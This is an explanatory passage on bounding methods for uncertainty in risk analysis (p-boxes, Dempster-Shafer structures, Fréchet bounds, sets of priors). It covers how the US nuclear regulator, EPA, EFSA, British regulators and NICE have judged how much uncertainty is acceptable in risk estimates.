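To combine two p-boxes, software cuts each into horizontal slices, which are intervals with probabilities attached. It then pairs every slice of one with every slice of the other, as *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers* describes.

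In this invented example, a power cut leaves a plant on batteries that last five hours. A crew has to travel there and repair a generator before the batteries run out. Travel time and repair time are each divided into two slices. The cells give the total time and, in brackets, its probability if the two times are independent.

| | Repair takes 1 to 2 hours (0.8) | Repair takes 6 to 10 hours (0.2) |
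|---|---|---|
| Travel takes 1 to 2 hours (0.5) | 2 to 4 hours (0.4) | 7 to 12 hours (0.1) |
| Travel takes 2 to 4 hours (0.5) | 3 to 6 hours (0.4) | 8 to 14 hours (0.1) |

In both cells on the right, the crew is always too late, so the chance of losing power is at least 20%. In the bottom left cell, the crew may be too late. If it always is, the chance rises to 60%. The chance of losing power is therefore between 20% and 60%. With 100 slices for each input, there would be 10,000 cells, but the method would be the same.

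A list of intervals with probabilities attached is called a Dempster-Shafer structure, after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. The lower figure, 0.2, is the "belief" that the crew is late, and the upper figure, 0.6, is its "plausibility". This form suits evidence recorded as intervals, such as inspection records that give a minimum and maximum size for each crack in a pipe. It can also hold slightly more information than a p-box. Ferson and colleagues compare two structures, one with equal probability on the intervals 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, the other with equal probability on 1 to 4 and 2 to 3. Both give the same p-box, but only the second guarantees at least a 50% chance that the value is between 2 and 3.

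Combining evidence from several sources is more contentious. Dempster's original rule discards whatever the sources disagree about and rescales the rest. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that a fault is electrical, another is 99% sure that it is mechanical, and both give the remaining 1% to a software error. The rule then makes a software error certain. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002) surveys rules that handle conflict differently.

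Intervals can also be too wide when an input appears more than once in a formula. If two components fail independently with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one fails is a + b − ab. When a and b are each between 0.2 and 0.6, calculating the range term by term gives 0.04 to 1.16, because the calculation uses a high value of a in one place and a low one in another. Writing the formula as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) uses each input only once and gives the correct range, 0.36 to 0.84.

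### Unknown dependence

Two safeguards fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.05. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.005. If nobody knows how their failures are related, the most that anyone can conclude is:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. For the two safeguards they are 0 and 0.05. The probability that both fail is 0.05 if the better safeguard fails only when the other also fails, and 0 if they never fail together.

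The upper bound is ten times the figure for independence, and further safeguards do not necessarily lower it. A third safeguard that fails with probability 0.1 would cut the figure for independence to 0.0005 but leave the upper bound at 0.05. Anyone who wants credit for several layers of protection therefore needs some evidence about how the layers' failures are related.

Partial knowledge of dependence can narrow the bounds. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) points out that an analyst may know the direction of a relationship without knowing its strength. For example, components with the same maker and repair history probably fail together at least as often as independent ones would. In that case, the lower bound for the two safeguards rises from 0 to 0.005, and independence becomes the most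 optimistic assumption the analyst can make.

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 between the two failures raises the probability that both occur from 0.005 to 0.018. Analysts who try different correlations have to be careful, because not every value is possible. In one example from Ferson and colleagues, two events have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, and a correlation of −1 would give them a joint probability of −0.124. The lowest possible correlation between them is about −0.34.

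Dependence matters much less when the question is whether at least one of several rare events happens. That probability is at least the largest of the individual probabilities and at most their sum. The cyber-misuse safety case described earlier had seven parts. If they were independent, each would need 99.3% confidence to give 95% for the whole. Without independence, 99.3% confidence in each part still gives at least 95% for the whole, because seven 0.7% chances of being wrong add up to 4.9%.

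In the power-cut example, a storm might slow both travel and repair. If the relationship between them is unknown, the chance of losing power is between 20% and 70%, instead of between 20% and 60%.

### Nested simulation and sets of priors

In a nested, or second-order, Monte Carlo simulation, an outer loop draws values for quantities uncertain through lack of knowledge, and an inner loop simulates random events. For the valve, the outer loop might draw a mean life of 22 years. The inner loop would then simulate thousands of valves with that mean life and record how many fail within five years. Repeating this for other mean lives gives a range of estimates for the chance of failure within five years.

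This method fits when the analyst can defend a distribution for the outer quantities and the decision-maker needs to see randomness and ignorance separately. If a uniform distribution for the mean life were justified, the analyst could report a 31% probability that the five-year failure chance is above 20%. If only the range is justified, the 31% is meaningless, and the analyst should report only the lowest and highest results. Random draws may miss those extremes, so *Efficient Algorithms for Mixed Aleatory-Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Radiation-Hardened Electronics* (Eldred and Swiler, 2009) searches for them with an optimisation method in the outer loop. It reports that this is more accurate and efficient than earlier approaches.

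Sets of priors are useful when there are some data but people disagree about which prior to start from. In robust Bayesian analysis, which the statistician James Berger helped to develop, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to every prior in a plausible set and reports the range of answers. If the answers are close, the choice of prior matters little.

For the generator that started 300 times without failing, suppose the set contains every prior equivalent to two imaginary starts, ranging from no failures to two. The estimated failure probability is then between 0 and 2/302, or about 0.7%. After 3,000 starts without a failure, the upper bound falls to about 0.07%. The lower bound stays at zero because no number of successful starts can rule out a generator that never fails.

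The set of priors has to be wide enough at the start, because if every prior gives some possibility a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Ferson and colleagues also show that the method can produce narrower distributions when the evidence conflicts with the priors, although one would expect such a conflict to leave an analyst less certain. In their example, the priors are centred between −1 and 1 and the new evidence points to a value between 14 and 16. The resulting distributions are centred between 2.7 and 10, which matches neither the priors nor the evidence, and each is narrower than the prior it came from.

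### The Sandia challenge and the Bayesian objection

Sandia held a workshop in 2002 to compare these methods on a common set of problems, and the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* published the results in 2004. In the simplest problem, the output is y = (a + b)^a, where a is between 0.1 and 1 and b is between 0 and 1. Interval analysis shows that y is between about 0.69 and 2. Suppose a system fails if y is above 1.7. If only the two intervals are known, the probability of failure could be anything from 0 to 1, but assuming that a and b are independent and uniformly distributed makes it about 2.5%.

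Other versions supplied several intervals from different sources. *Approximate Interval Method for Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation using Polynomial Chaos* (2011) later applied the Dempster-Shafer approach, also called evidence theory, to one of the workshop's algebraic problems. None of the output intervals lay entirely above 1.7, so the lower bound on the probability of failure was zero. Three intervals crossed 1.7, and their combined probability gave the upper bound.

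According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Epistemic Uncertainty Project*, the workshop had 14 invited and seven submitted papers, and each author chose which problems to address. The papers therefore do not provide a controlled comparison of methods. The organisers' closing article in the journal reported wide disagreement about methods but substantial agreement about the answers.

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) rejected the premise, arguing that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty and that the information in the problems was unlike what experts can realistically give. An engineer who can give a range usually knows something more, such as that the highest values would be surprising. Vreman and colleagues made a similar point about experts on health models. O'Hagan and Oakley still solved some of the problems, using a Bayesian method that allows for imprecision in what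 experts say.

Bayesians also object that the bounds may be too wide to decide anything, as with a failure probability between 0 and 1. They further argue that a choice requires a single probability in any case. For example, someone who declines to pay £1 million to remove a risk of losing £100 million is acting as if the probability of the loss were below 1%.

The usual reply to the first objection is that a wide bound correctly shows that the evidence does not settle the matter. In the algebraic problem, the 2.5% comes entirely from the assumed distributions, and nobody knows whether those are right, so a decision-maker should not rely on it. This is a good reason to report the bound, but it does not help anyone who has to decide now.

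The statistician Peter Walley distinguished what a person chooses from what they believe. He defined the lower probability of an event as the most a person would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability as the least for which they would sell the same bet. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) explains that this allows a person to be undecided at prices in between. They may still have to choose, but their choice does not prove that they had a precise probability beforehand.

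O'Hagan and Oakley's point about elicitation is harder to answer, because an analyst who reports only a range discards evidence when the expert can say more. Bounds are best kept for inputs where careful questioning yields only a range, or where experts' distributions differ so much that no single one is defensible.

### Deciding with bounds

Bounds on a risk are easiest to use when there is a fixed limit. If the upper bound is below the limit, the system passes, and if the lower bound is above it, the system fails. If the limit is between the bounds, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. In a safety case the developer has it, so reviewers should reject the system or ask for more evidence.

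Choosing between several options is harder. Suppose a plant has a fault that could cause £1,000 million of damage, and engineers can say only that the probability of this damage is between 0.1% and 1%. A partial repair costs £1.5 million and halves the probability. A full repair costs £4 million and removes the risk. The table gives expected losses in millions of pounds, including the cost of the repair. Regret is how much an option's expected loss exceeds that of the best option at the same probability.

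| Option | Loss at 0.1% | Loss at 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Partial repair | 2 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Full repair | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Some options can be ruled out without knowing the probability. Replacing the whole system would cost £11 million, which is more than the expected loss from doing nothing, even at a probability of 1%. A second contractor's offer to do the same partial repair for £2.5 million can also be ruled out, because it is £1 million worse than the cheaper repair at every probability. Its range of losses, £3 million to £7.5 million, still overlaps with that of every option in the table. Analysts should therefore compare options at the same probability and not just check whether their ranges overlap.

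None of the three options in the table can be ruled out, because each is best for some probability in the range. Doing nothing is best below 0.3%, the partial repair between 0.3% and 0.5%, and the full repair above 0.5%. A cautious owner who minimises the worst expected loss would choose the full repair, while one who minimises the largest regret would choose the partial repair. Neither rule is logically required. The first gives no weight to money wasted if the risk turns out to be small, and under the second, adding a new option can change which of the existing ones ranks best.

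If the owner can wait, the thresholds show what to investigate. A study that could establish whether the probability is above 0.5% would help, but merely narrowing the range from 0.1–1% to 0.2–0.9% would not rule out any of the three options.

### Which authorities accept bounds

NASA (2017) states that its modelling and simulation standards require uncertainty quantification. That requirement does not by itself require or endorse p-boxes, but NASA has treated bounds as a normal way to describe an input. For a challenge it launched in 2013, NASA specified some inputs as distributions, some as intervals and some as p-boxes. It invited more than 100 experts, and eleven groups from government, industry and universities took part. For a 2025 challenge from NASA and the risk-management company DNV, Schneider and Hanss (2025) used possibility theory, another bounding approach, and expected their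 results to be among the more conservative.

In the mid-2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed contamination of the Housatonic River using both Monte Carlo simulation and probability bounds analysis, which is calculation with p-boxes.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has gone further by including the method in its general guidance. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires every EFSA assessment to consider uncertainty but lets assessors choose how to analyse it. It recommends probability bounds analysis as the easiest way to deal with possible dependence between inputs.

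Their example concerns a contaminant in food. Experts judge that there is less than a 10% chance that its concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg, and less than a 5% chance that consumption of the food exceeds 0.2 kg a day. Intake can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg a day only if at least one of those limits is exceeded. The chance of that is less than 10% + 5% = 15%, however the two uncertainties are related. This method is more practical than a strict p-box because the experts do not have to supply full distributions or guarantee that their limits are never exceeded.

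*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a companion document by EFSA's scientific committee, calls probability the preferred measure of uncertainty because decision-makers need to know how likely each outcome is. It lists probability bounds analysis as a quantitative method for combining partial statements of uncertainty about the inputs. The method may also help measure how much protection a conservative approach gives, according to the document. The guidance also warns that allowing for every possible dependence often produces a wide range.

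EFSA requires assessors who cannot exclude any probability between 0% and 100% to report the answer as inconclusive or unknown. They are not allowed to report 50% instead, and decision-makers then decide what to do without an answer.

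## What nuclear regulators accepted as adequate

A nuclear regulator has to approve or refuse a plant's request, whereas food assessors can report that a question has no answer yet. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took more than twenty years to decide how much uncertainty it could accept in the estimates behind such decisions. It now compares the mean of the uncertainty distribution with a published figure and also requires other kinds of evidence. An early failure explains much of this caution.

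### The error bands of 1975

The Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, put the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based this on detailed models of two plants. For harm to the public, the team gave error bands in each direction of a factor of five on the probabilities and a factor of four on the size of the consequences. According to the study's public summary, an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely across 100 reactors as a meteorite strike killing that many.

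Some of the estimates depended on a weak treatment of failures with a shared cause. If two components might fail together, the team took as a lower bound the probability that both would fail if their failures were independent, and as an upper bound the failure probability of the more reliable component. It then used the geometric mean of the two bounds, although nothing about the equipment made that value more likely than any other between them. For the earlier example of safeguards that fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.05, the bounds are 0.005 and 0.05, and the geometric mean is 0.016.

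The NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the panel reported that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its error bands. It found that the team had not been able to credit operators for improvising during an accident, which pushed the estimates up. The team had also treated shared causes of failure inadequately and might have left accidents out, which pushed them down. The panel thought the summary described the study poorly, but it praised event trees and fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more.

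In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. The accident therefore made its ranking of the dangers look better, though it did not support the estimate of overall risk. One accident is weak evidence for a ranking, but this one helped persuade the NRC to keep developing the study's method.

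### Five plants and their spread

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and treated uncertainty much more thoroughly. For questions that data could not settle, such as how badly the pump seals would leak without cooling, panels of experts gave probability distributions, which the analysts combined with equal weights. The analysts published a draft in 1987, redid the elicitation after reviewers criticised it, and published the final version in 1990.

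They then used Latin hypercube sampling to draw about 200 sets of input values for most of the plants, and ran each set through the whole chain of models, from accident frequency to the behaviour of the containment building, the amount of radioactive material released and the health effects. The table gives the results for core damage frequency (CDF) from faults inside the plant.

| Plant | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
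|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Peach Bottom | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Sequoyah | 12 | 37 | 57 | 180 |
| Grand Gulf | 0.17 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 12 |
| Zion | 110 | 240 | 340 | 840 |

*CDF per million reactor-years*

The 95th percentile is about 8 times the 5th at Zion and about 70 times the 5th at Grand Gulf. The plants with the lowest estimates also have the widest relative uncertainty, as one would expect if their remaining risk comes from rare combinations of failures that have few records.

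Zion's figure was high mainly because several systems depended on one supply of cooling water. The owner made changes that cut the estimated mean to about 60 per million. The study was useful for guiding these changes even though its total was uncertain, because the dependence was a problem at any plausible value of the inputs.

For earthquakes, the analysts ran the models with both of the hazard studies that had disagreed so widely, one by Livermore and one by the Electric Power Research Institute. At Surry, the mean CDF from earthquakes was about 120 per million with Livermore's hazard estimates and 25 per million with the Institute's. At Peach Bottom, the figures were 77 and 3. Readers could see that the choice of study made a larger proportional difference at Peach Bottom.

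### The present guidelines and the choice of the mean

NUREG-1150 described uncertainty but did not specify how much was acceptable. Since 1998, the NRC has done so for changes to operating plants in Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current version is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Licensees may use other methods if they can justify them.

| Increase in CDF (per million reactor-years) | How the NRC treats the request |
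|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it, normally without requiring a figure for total CDF |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the licensee can reasonably show that total CDF is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of guidelines, ten times stricter, applies to large early release frequency (LERF), the frequency of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency services can protect people nearby. A request has to satisfy both sets.

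The NRC could have allowed any increase in risk that left the public adequately protected. It chose to allow only small ones because the estimates are uncertain and because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. It calls the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry", so an estimate of 1.1 is not automatically worse than one of 0.9. But a licensee that approves its own changes under an existing programme must treat the figures as firm limits.

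Licensees compare the mean of the uncertainty distribution with these figures. The NRC explains this only by how it developed the guidelines, which come from its 1986 safety goals. Those goals limited the risk from a plant to 0.1% of the other risks that people nearby face. The Commission adopted mean estimates for the comparison, partly because cost-benefit analysis customarily uses them. Means are also convenient because the mean for fire plus the mean for flooding gives the mean for both, which does not work for medians or 95th percentiles.

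The mean also rises with uncertainty, which is a less obvious advantage. If three plants each have a median core damage frequency of 20 per million, with lognormal distributions of different widths, the plant with the widest distribution has the highest mean.

| 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that the true CDF is above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the median | 25 | 37% |
| 10 times the median | 53 | 24% |
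| 30 times the median | 170 | 15% |

*CDF per million reactor-years*

The best guess is the same in every row, but the last plant has a mean above 100 because its owner knows so little. The upper tail raises the mean, and low values can't offset it by much because a frequency cannot fall below zero. A licensee can lower its mean by doing research that narrows the distribution, even if the median stays the same.

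A licensee's calculated mean can also fall without any improvement in the plant if its experts are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow, as experts often do. The mean is also not a cautious upper limit. If a plant has a mean CDF of exactly 100 per million and a 95th percentile ten times its median, the true frequency has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 100, and the 95th percentile is about 380.

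The mean covers only the uncertainties that the analyst has modeled as distributions. For the rest, the NRC relies on sensitivity studies of key assumptions. Licensees have to consider an alternative assumption only if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as that of the original, and they do not have to search exhaustively for alternatives. This keeps the work manageable, but it may exclude a minority view that later proves right.

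### More scrutiny near the limit

Drouin and colleagues describe a procedure for treating uncertainty in which stage G is the NRC's review. The staff first check how far the mean result is from the acceptance guideline, because that distance determines how convincing the licensee's case has to be.

| Mean result | What follows |
|---|---|
| About ten times lower than the guideline, or more | A qualitative argument about uncertainty can be enough, and the staff generally do not audit the model |
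| Within a factor of ten, but not near the guideline | The staff look harder at the findings of peer reviewers and may examine key assumptions, but an audit is unlikely |
| Slightly below or slightly above the guideline | The staff expect numerical evidence and extra precautions, and will probably audit the main issues |
| Clearly above the guideline | The staff normally refuse, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk |

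The staff use the mean for this classification even if the upper tail looks worse. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, the mean is comfortably below the guideline but the 95th percentile is close to it. The staff would still classify the request as comfortably below the guideline. They look more closely at the shape of the distribution only when the mean is near the guideline.

The invented plant with two generators has a mean CDF of 31 per million against a limit of 50, but its 95th percentile is roughly 100. There is no exact boundary between comfortably below the limit and near it, so the staff have to judge which describes the mean. The review is fairly light if they decide it is comfortably below, but if they decide it is near, the licensee has to treat every relevant modelling assumption as key and prepare for an audit.

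This system reserves effort for cases where uncertainty could change the decision. Doing less analysis when there is a tenfold margin is reasonable if the estimate is probably not wrong by a factor of ten. But Livermore's revision cut its mean hazard estimates by a factor of 5 to 30, and a plant's estimate can be wrong by more than that if its analysts leave out an important hazard. The staff therefore check what the model leaves out even when the result is low, and they can reject a request if the licensee has not justified an omission.

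A licensee whose result is too high can refine the analysis and try again. In an industry example that Drouin and colleagues summarise, the first results could have exceeded the guidelines. The analysts removed some pessimistic assumptions from the fire model, added precautions and then met the guidelines. Each correction may be sound, but analysts have a strong incentive to look for excessive pessimism after a bad result and little incentive to look for excessive optimism after a good one.

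Extra precautions need the same scrutiny. For example, a licensee might post someone to watch for fires while a fire barrier is out of place. This helps if the likely fires grow slowly, but Drouin and colleagues point out that it is useless against a high-energy electrical fault, which does its damage at once.

### Evidence that is not a number

The NRC calls its decisions "risk-informed". It distinguishes them from "risk-based" decisions, which depend solely on the numerical results, according to the NRC's course for users of the procedure. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, keeping any increase in risk small is one of five principles that a change must meet. The change must also comply with the regulations or come with a request for an exemption, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins and include monitoring.

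Defence in depth also protects against failures that nobody has imagined. The NRC divides it into four layers. The design should make disturbances rare, safety systems should keep a disturbance from damaging the core, the containment should hold radioactive material if the core is damaged, and emergency plans should protect people if the containment fails.

Licensees have to consider seven aspects of defence in depth, including whether a change keeps a reasonable balance among the layers. Suppose a licensee calculated that core damage was extremely unlikely and asked to stop maintaining part of the containment. The calculated increase in risk might be tiny, but the plant's safety would depend much more on the claim that core damage is unlikely. If that claim were wrong, the public would have less protection from a damaged core.

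The licensee should also not rely too much on procedures to replace equipment. If it removes an automatic system and tells operators to do the job by hand, the model may show little change in core damage frequency (CDF). But that result depends on an estimate of human error, which is usually harder to make than an estimate of mechanical reliability.

No formula sets how much defence in depth is enough. When the NRC revised the guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, objected in its comments that the listed aspects might be too prescriptive. It pointed out that the Commission had told its staff not to develop a formal agency-wide definition of defence in depth with criteria for adequacy. Relying on judgement lets reviewers deal with unusual designs, but it also makes their decisions harder to predict or challenge.

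A licensee can use monitoring to test an assumption after the NRC has approved a change. Suppose a licensee wants to relax the special quality checks on some valves, and nobody has a model of how this affects their reliability. Instead of predicting the new failure rate, the licensee can assume an upper limit, such as three times the current rate, and show that even this would increase the plant's risk only slightly. It can then track failures to confirm that the rate stays below that limit. Drouin and colleagues describe an approach of this kind.

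Peer review checks the quality of the risk model itself. Two engineering societies publish a standard with detailed requirements for a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and independent reviewers check each plant's PRA against it. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, a web page last updated in March 2025, explains that the agency's staff can then concentrate on key assumptions and the problems the reviewers found, rather than examine thousands of pages of model in depth for every request.

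The standard makes PRAs easier to compare and catches many mistakes. It cannot show that a CDF of 10 per million is correct, because no plant runs long enough to test that. Reviewers from the same profession may also share the modellers' blind spots.

### Release curves in New Mexico, and British practice

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead limited the probability of large releases from the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for plutonium-contaminated waste in a salt bed in New Mexico. Under its rules, 40 CFR 191 and 194, the chance that releases over 10,000 years exceed a specified limit must be below 1 in 10, and the chance that they exceed ten times that limit must be below 1 in 1,000.

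The operator uses a nested simulation of the kind described earlier. The outer loop draws values for fixed quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as how easily fluids move through the rock, and the inner loop simulates chance events, such as someone drilling into the waste by accident. Each set of values gives a curve showing the probability that a release will exceed each size. The operator has to show the EPA the full range of curves.

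The number of curves follows from a requirement about extreme cases. With at least 95% probability, the highest curve at the regulatory limits must lie above the 99th percentile of all the curves the distributions could produce. One random curve has a 99% chance of falling below that percentile, so n curves all do so with probability 0.99^n:

1 − 0.99^n ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ 299

The U.S. Department of Energy, which runs the repository, used 300.

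The decision depends on the mean curve. The operator must show with at least 95% statistical confidence that the mean meets the limits. Suppose that 290 of the 300 curves give a 1% chance of exceeding the basic limit and the other 10 give a 90% chance. The mean is about 4%, and the upper confidence limit is between 5% and 6%. The repository therefore meets the 10% requirement, although one in thirty sets of assumptions gives a probability far above 10%.

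The 95% concerns only the error from running a limited number of simulations, so it does not mean that the repository is 95% likely to be safe.

British regulators use numerical targets but put more weight on the supporting argument. The Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes its targets in pairs. For the annual risk of death to a person off the site, the upper target is 1 in 10,000 and the lower is 1 in a million. A licensee should normally do better than the upper target, but the law also requires it to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Inspectors mainly use the lower target to decide when they can stop pressing for more analysis. A licensee therefore has to explain in its safety case why it rejected the remaining improvements, even if its risk estimate is below a limit.

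### What the models missed at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The owner had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, but the one that followed was roughly 14 metres high. It flooded the basements that held most of the emergency generators and electrical switchgear, and the cores of three reactors melted.

The plant's risk assessments had concentrated on faults that start inside the plant, so a low CDF from them did not measure the risk from tsunamis. They also treated each reactor separately, and a per-reactor CDF does not show how likely several reactors are to melt down together. If three reactors each have a CDF of 1 in 100,000 per year and their accidents are independent, the chance that all three melt down in the same year is 1 in a million billion. If every accident is caused by the same flood, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

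The physicist M. V. Ramana argued in *Beyond our imagination* (2011) that severe accidents had happened far more often than the models predicted. He thought the method was poor at anticipating a single event that disables several safety systems. In the NRC guide discussed earlier, Siu and colleagues respond to the argument about frequency that a simple count treats very different reactors as alike. That response does not address Ramana's point about shared causes of failure, which the Lewis panel had also raised in 1978.

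Defenders of PRA reply that Japan did not use it properly. James Acton and Mark Hibbs, in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), concluded that the plant's owner and the regulator fell short of international practice and paid too little attention to evidence of past large tsunamis. In 2008 the owner's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences. An analyst who put that height into a plant model would have found at once that the generators and switchgear would flood.

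This is a good defence of PRA as a method, but a poor one of the company's estimates. A thorough PRA could have revealed the danger, but nobody outside the company could have learned that from those estimates. Someone can say after any accident that a better analysis would have included it, but a regulator needs to know beforehand whether the analysis is good enough.

The NRC's response relied heavily on defence in depth. In 2012 it ordered plants to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment for a loss of power at all the reactors on a site after an extreme natural event. Plants did not first have to show that such an event was likely. The models have progressed more slowly. In March 2025, according to the NRC, the engineering societies were still developing standards for PRAs that cover several reactors together.

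### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations completely. Some of the resulting changes give risk estimates a larger role, and others let applicants do without a full PRA.

In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors. According to slides from a 2026 conference of IAPSAM, an association of risk analysts, Part 53 makes risk assessment the primary evidence, whereas under the older rules a PRA supports a case that rests mainly on compliance with design criteria. The rule accepts a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination, as quoted in *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (Reckley, 2026). Applicants can use bounding methods for any hazard if they give an acceptable technical basis, but they must still address uncertainty.

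The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, welcomes this flexibility in *Part 53*. New designs lack the operating records that a good PRA needs, and a sound upper bound may be less misleading than a detailed model full of guesses. But it is difficult to decide whether a bound is sound. In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on draft guidance for its reviewers, *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), which covers both PRAs and the alternatives.

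*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, describes a rule proposed in July 2026 that would let licensees use risk estimates to make more changes without asking for approval. A change would have to add less than 0.5 per million reactor-years to the plant's CDF, half the lowest limit in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and the total CDF would have to stay below 100 per million reactor-years.

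The numerical limit is stricter, but the NRC would no longer review these changes in advance. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought that decades of peer review could ease concerns about the quality of the PRAs. It was more worried about defence in depth and safety margins. Licensees would have to document that they had maintained both, but the draft guidance gave them few criteria for judging whether they had. NRC staff currently check these judgements when they review a request. The committee recommended that staff focus on them in early audits of changes that licensees approve themselves.

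The same proposal departs from the mean in one place. Engineers would sort the events that can start an accident by the upper 95% confidence bound on their frequency. Events at or above 100 per million reactor-years would need the traditional conservative analysis, and those between 1 and 100 could have a more realistic one. Suppose an event has a median frequency of 12 per million reactor-years and a 95th percentile of 120. It would get the conservative analysis even though its mean is only about 32. Poorly understood events would therefore get stricter treatment, as they would under the mean, but to a greater degree.

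Guidance on how to report such analyses has sometimes been unclear. The NRC found an industry list of minimum contents unclear. Its own *Preparing Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics Submittals* (2025), a draft revision of a guide on estimating how likely metal components are to crack, asked applicants to cover the uncertainty in inputs, the stability of the simulation and sensitivity to assumptions. The NRC dropped this draft in June 2026 because it did not provide the clarity staff wanted either, according to the NRC's 2026 notice of the same title.

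The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also questioned a statement in the new draft guidance that compliance with the existing rules inherently provides adequate defence in depth. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, because the rules came from experience with them. It did not think this was evident for reactors with new coolants and safety systems and little operating history, and suggested that their designers assess defence in depth separately.

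## What health technology appraisal accepted as adequate

NICE, which appraises treatments for England's health service, compares an average result with a published figure and examines doubtful cases more closely, as the US nuclear regulator does. NICE makes such decisions much more often than the regulator, and it can pay for a medicine temporarily while researchers find out how well it works.

### How a committee decides

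A company that wants the National Health Service (NHS) to fund its medicine usually submits evidence and an economic model. An outside assessment group reviews them, and a committee hears from clinicians and patients before it decides. If the committee recommends the medicine, the NHS normally has to fund it within three months.

The main figure is the cost per QALY, which NICE defines as the expected extra cost divided by the expected extra QALYs. In an earlier example, a treatment cost an extra £10,000 and added 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 QALYs, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean gain is 0.5 QALYs, so the cost is £20,000 per QALY. Calculating the cost per QALY in each case and then averaging the three, weighted by probability, gives £26,750, because the worst case costs £50,000 per QALY. The £20,000 figure is the right one for a health service that wants to know how much health it can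 expect for its money.

Committees compare the result with a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, or with £100,000 for certain treatments for very rare diseases. If a committee refuses a treatment below £25,000, it has to say whether it doubts the model's inputs, the certainty of the estimate or both. Above £25,000, it has to consider how certain the estimate is, along with health inequalities and any benefits the model does not capture. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case to recommend the treatment.

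In principle, the limit should reflect the health that other patients lose when the NHS spends money on something new. NICE accepts that it lacks the information to calculate this loss, and its original range of £20,000 to £30,000 was not based on empirical evidence about it. The government decided on the present range, which NICE announced on 1 December 2025 and added to its manual on 31 March 2026. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* describes the change as the first formal increase since NICE began work in 1999. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, and expects the increase to add three to five approvals a year.

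The new range applies to appraisals already under way, so it can change how a committee treats a drug even when there is no new evidence. The drug in the earlier survival example cost £28,000 per QALY when the analyst averaged two assumptions about its long-term effect. That figure was near the top of the old range and is near the bottom of the new one.

### The 2004 requirement

In 2004 NICE began to require a probabilistic sensitivity analysis with every cost-effectiveness model submitted to it. Claxton and colleagues explained that one reason was to show committees how uncertain their decisions were.

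NICE's 2008 methods guide, quoted in *Sensitivity analysis in economic evaluation* (Andronis, Barton and Bryan, 2009), gave another reason for probabilistic analysis, which is that it gives the best estimate of the average itself when the model is nonlinear. Suppose patients on a drug die at a constant rate that is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per 100 patient-years. They live for 10 years on average in the first case and 3.3 years in the second, so their expected survival is 6.7 years. Running the model once with the average death rate of 20 gives only 5 years. A probabilistic analysis can therefore change a decision even if the committee never looks at the spread of the results.

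### What the manual asks for now

The current manual still requires analysts to assess uncertainty in several ways, because a simulation covers only what they have built into it.

| Subject | What NICE asks for |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | A probabilistic result where possible, unless the model is linear |
| Distributions | A choice that represents the evidence, with separate runs for plausible alternatives |
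| Correlations | Consideration of the evidence for them, and a clear statement of the assumptions |
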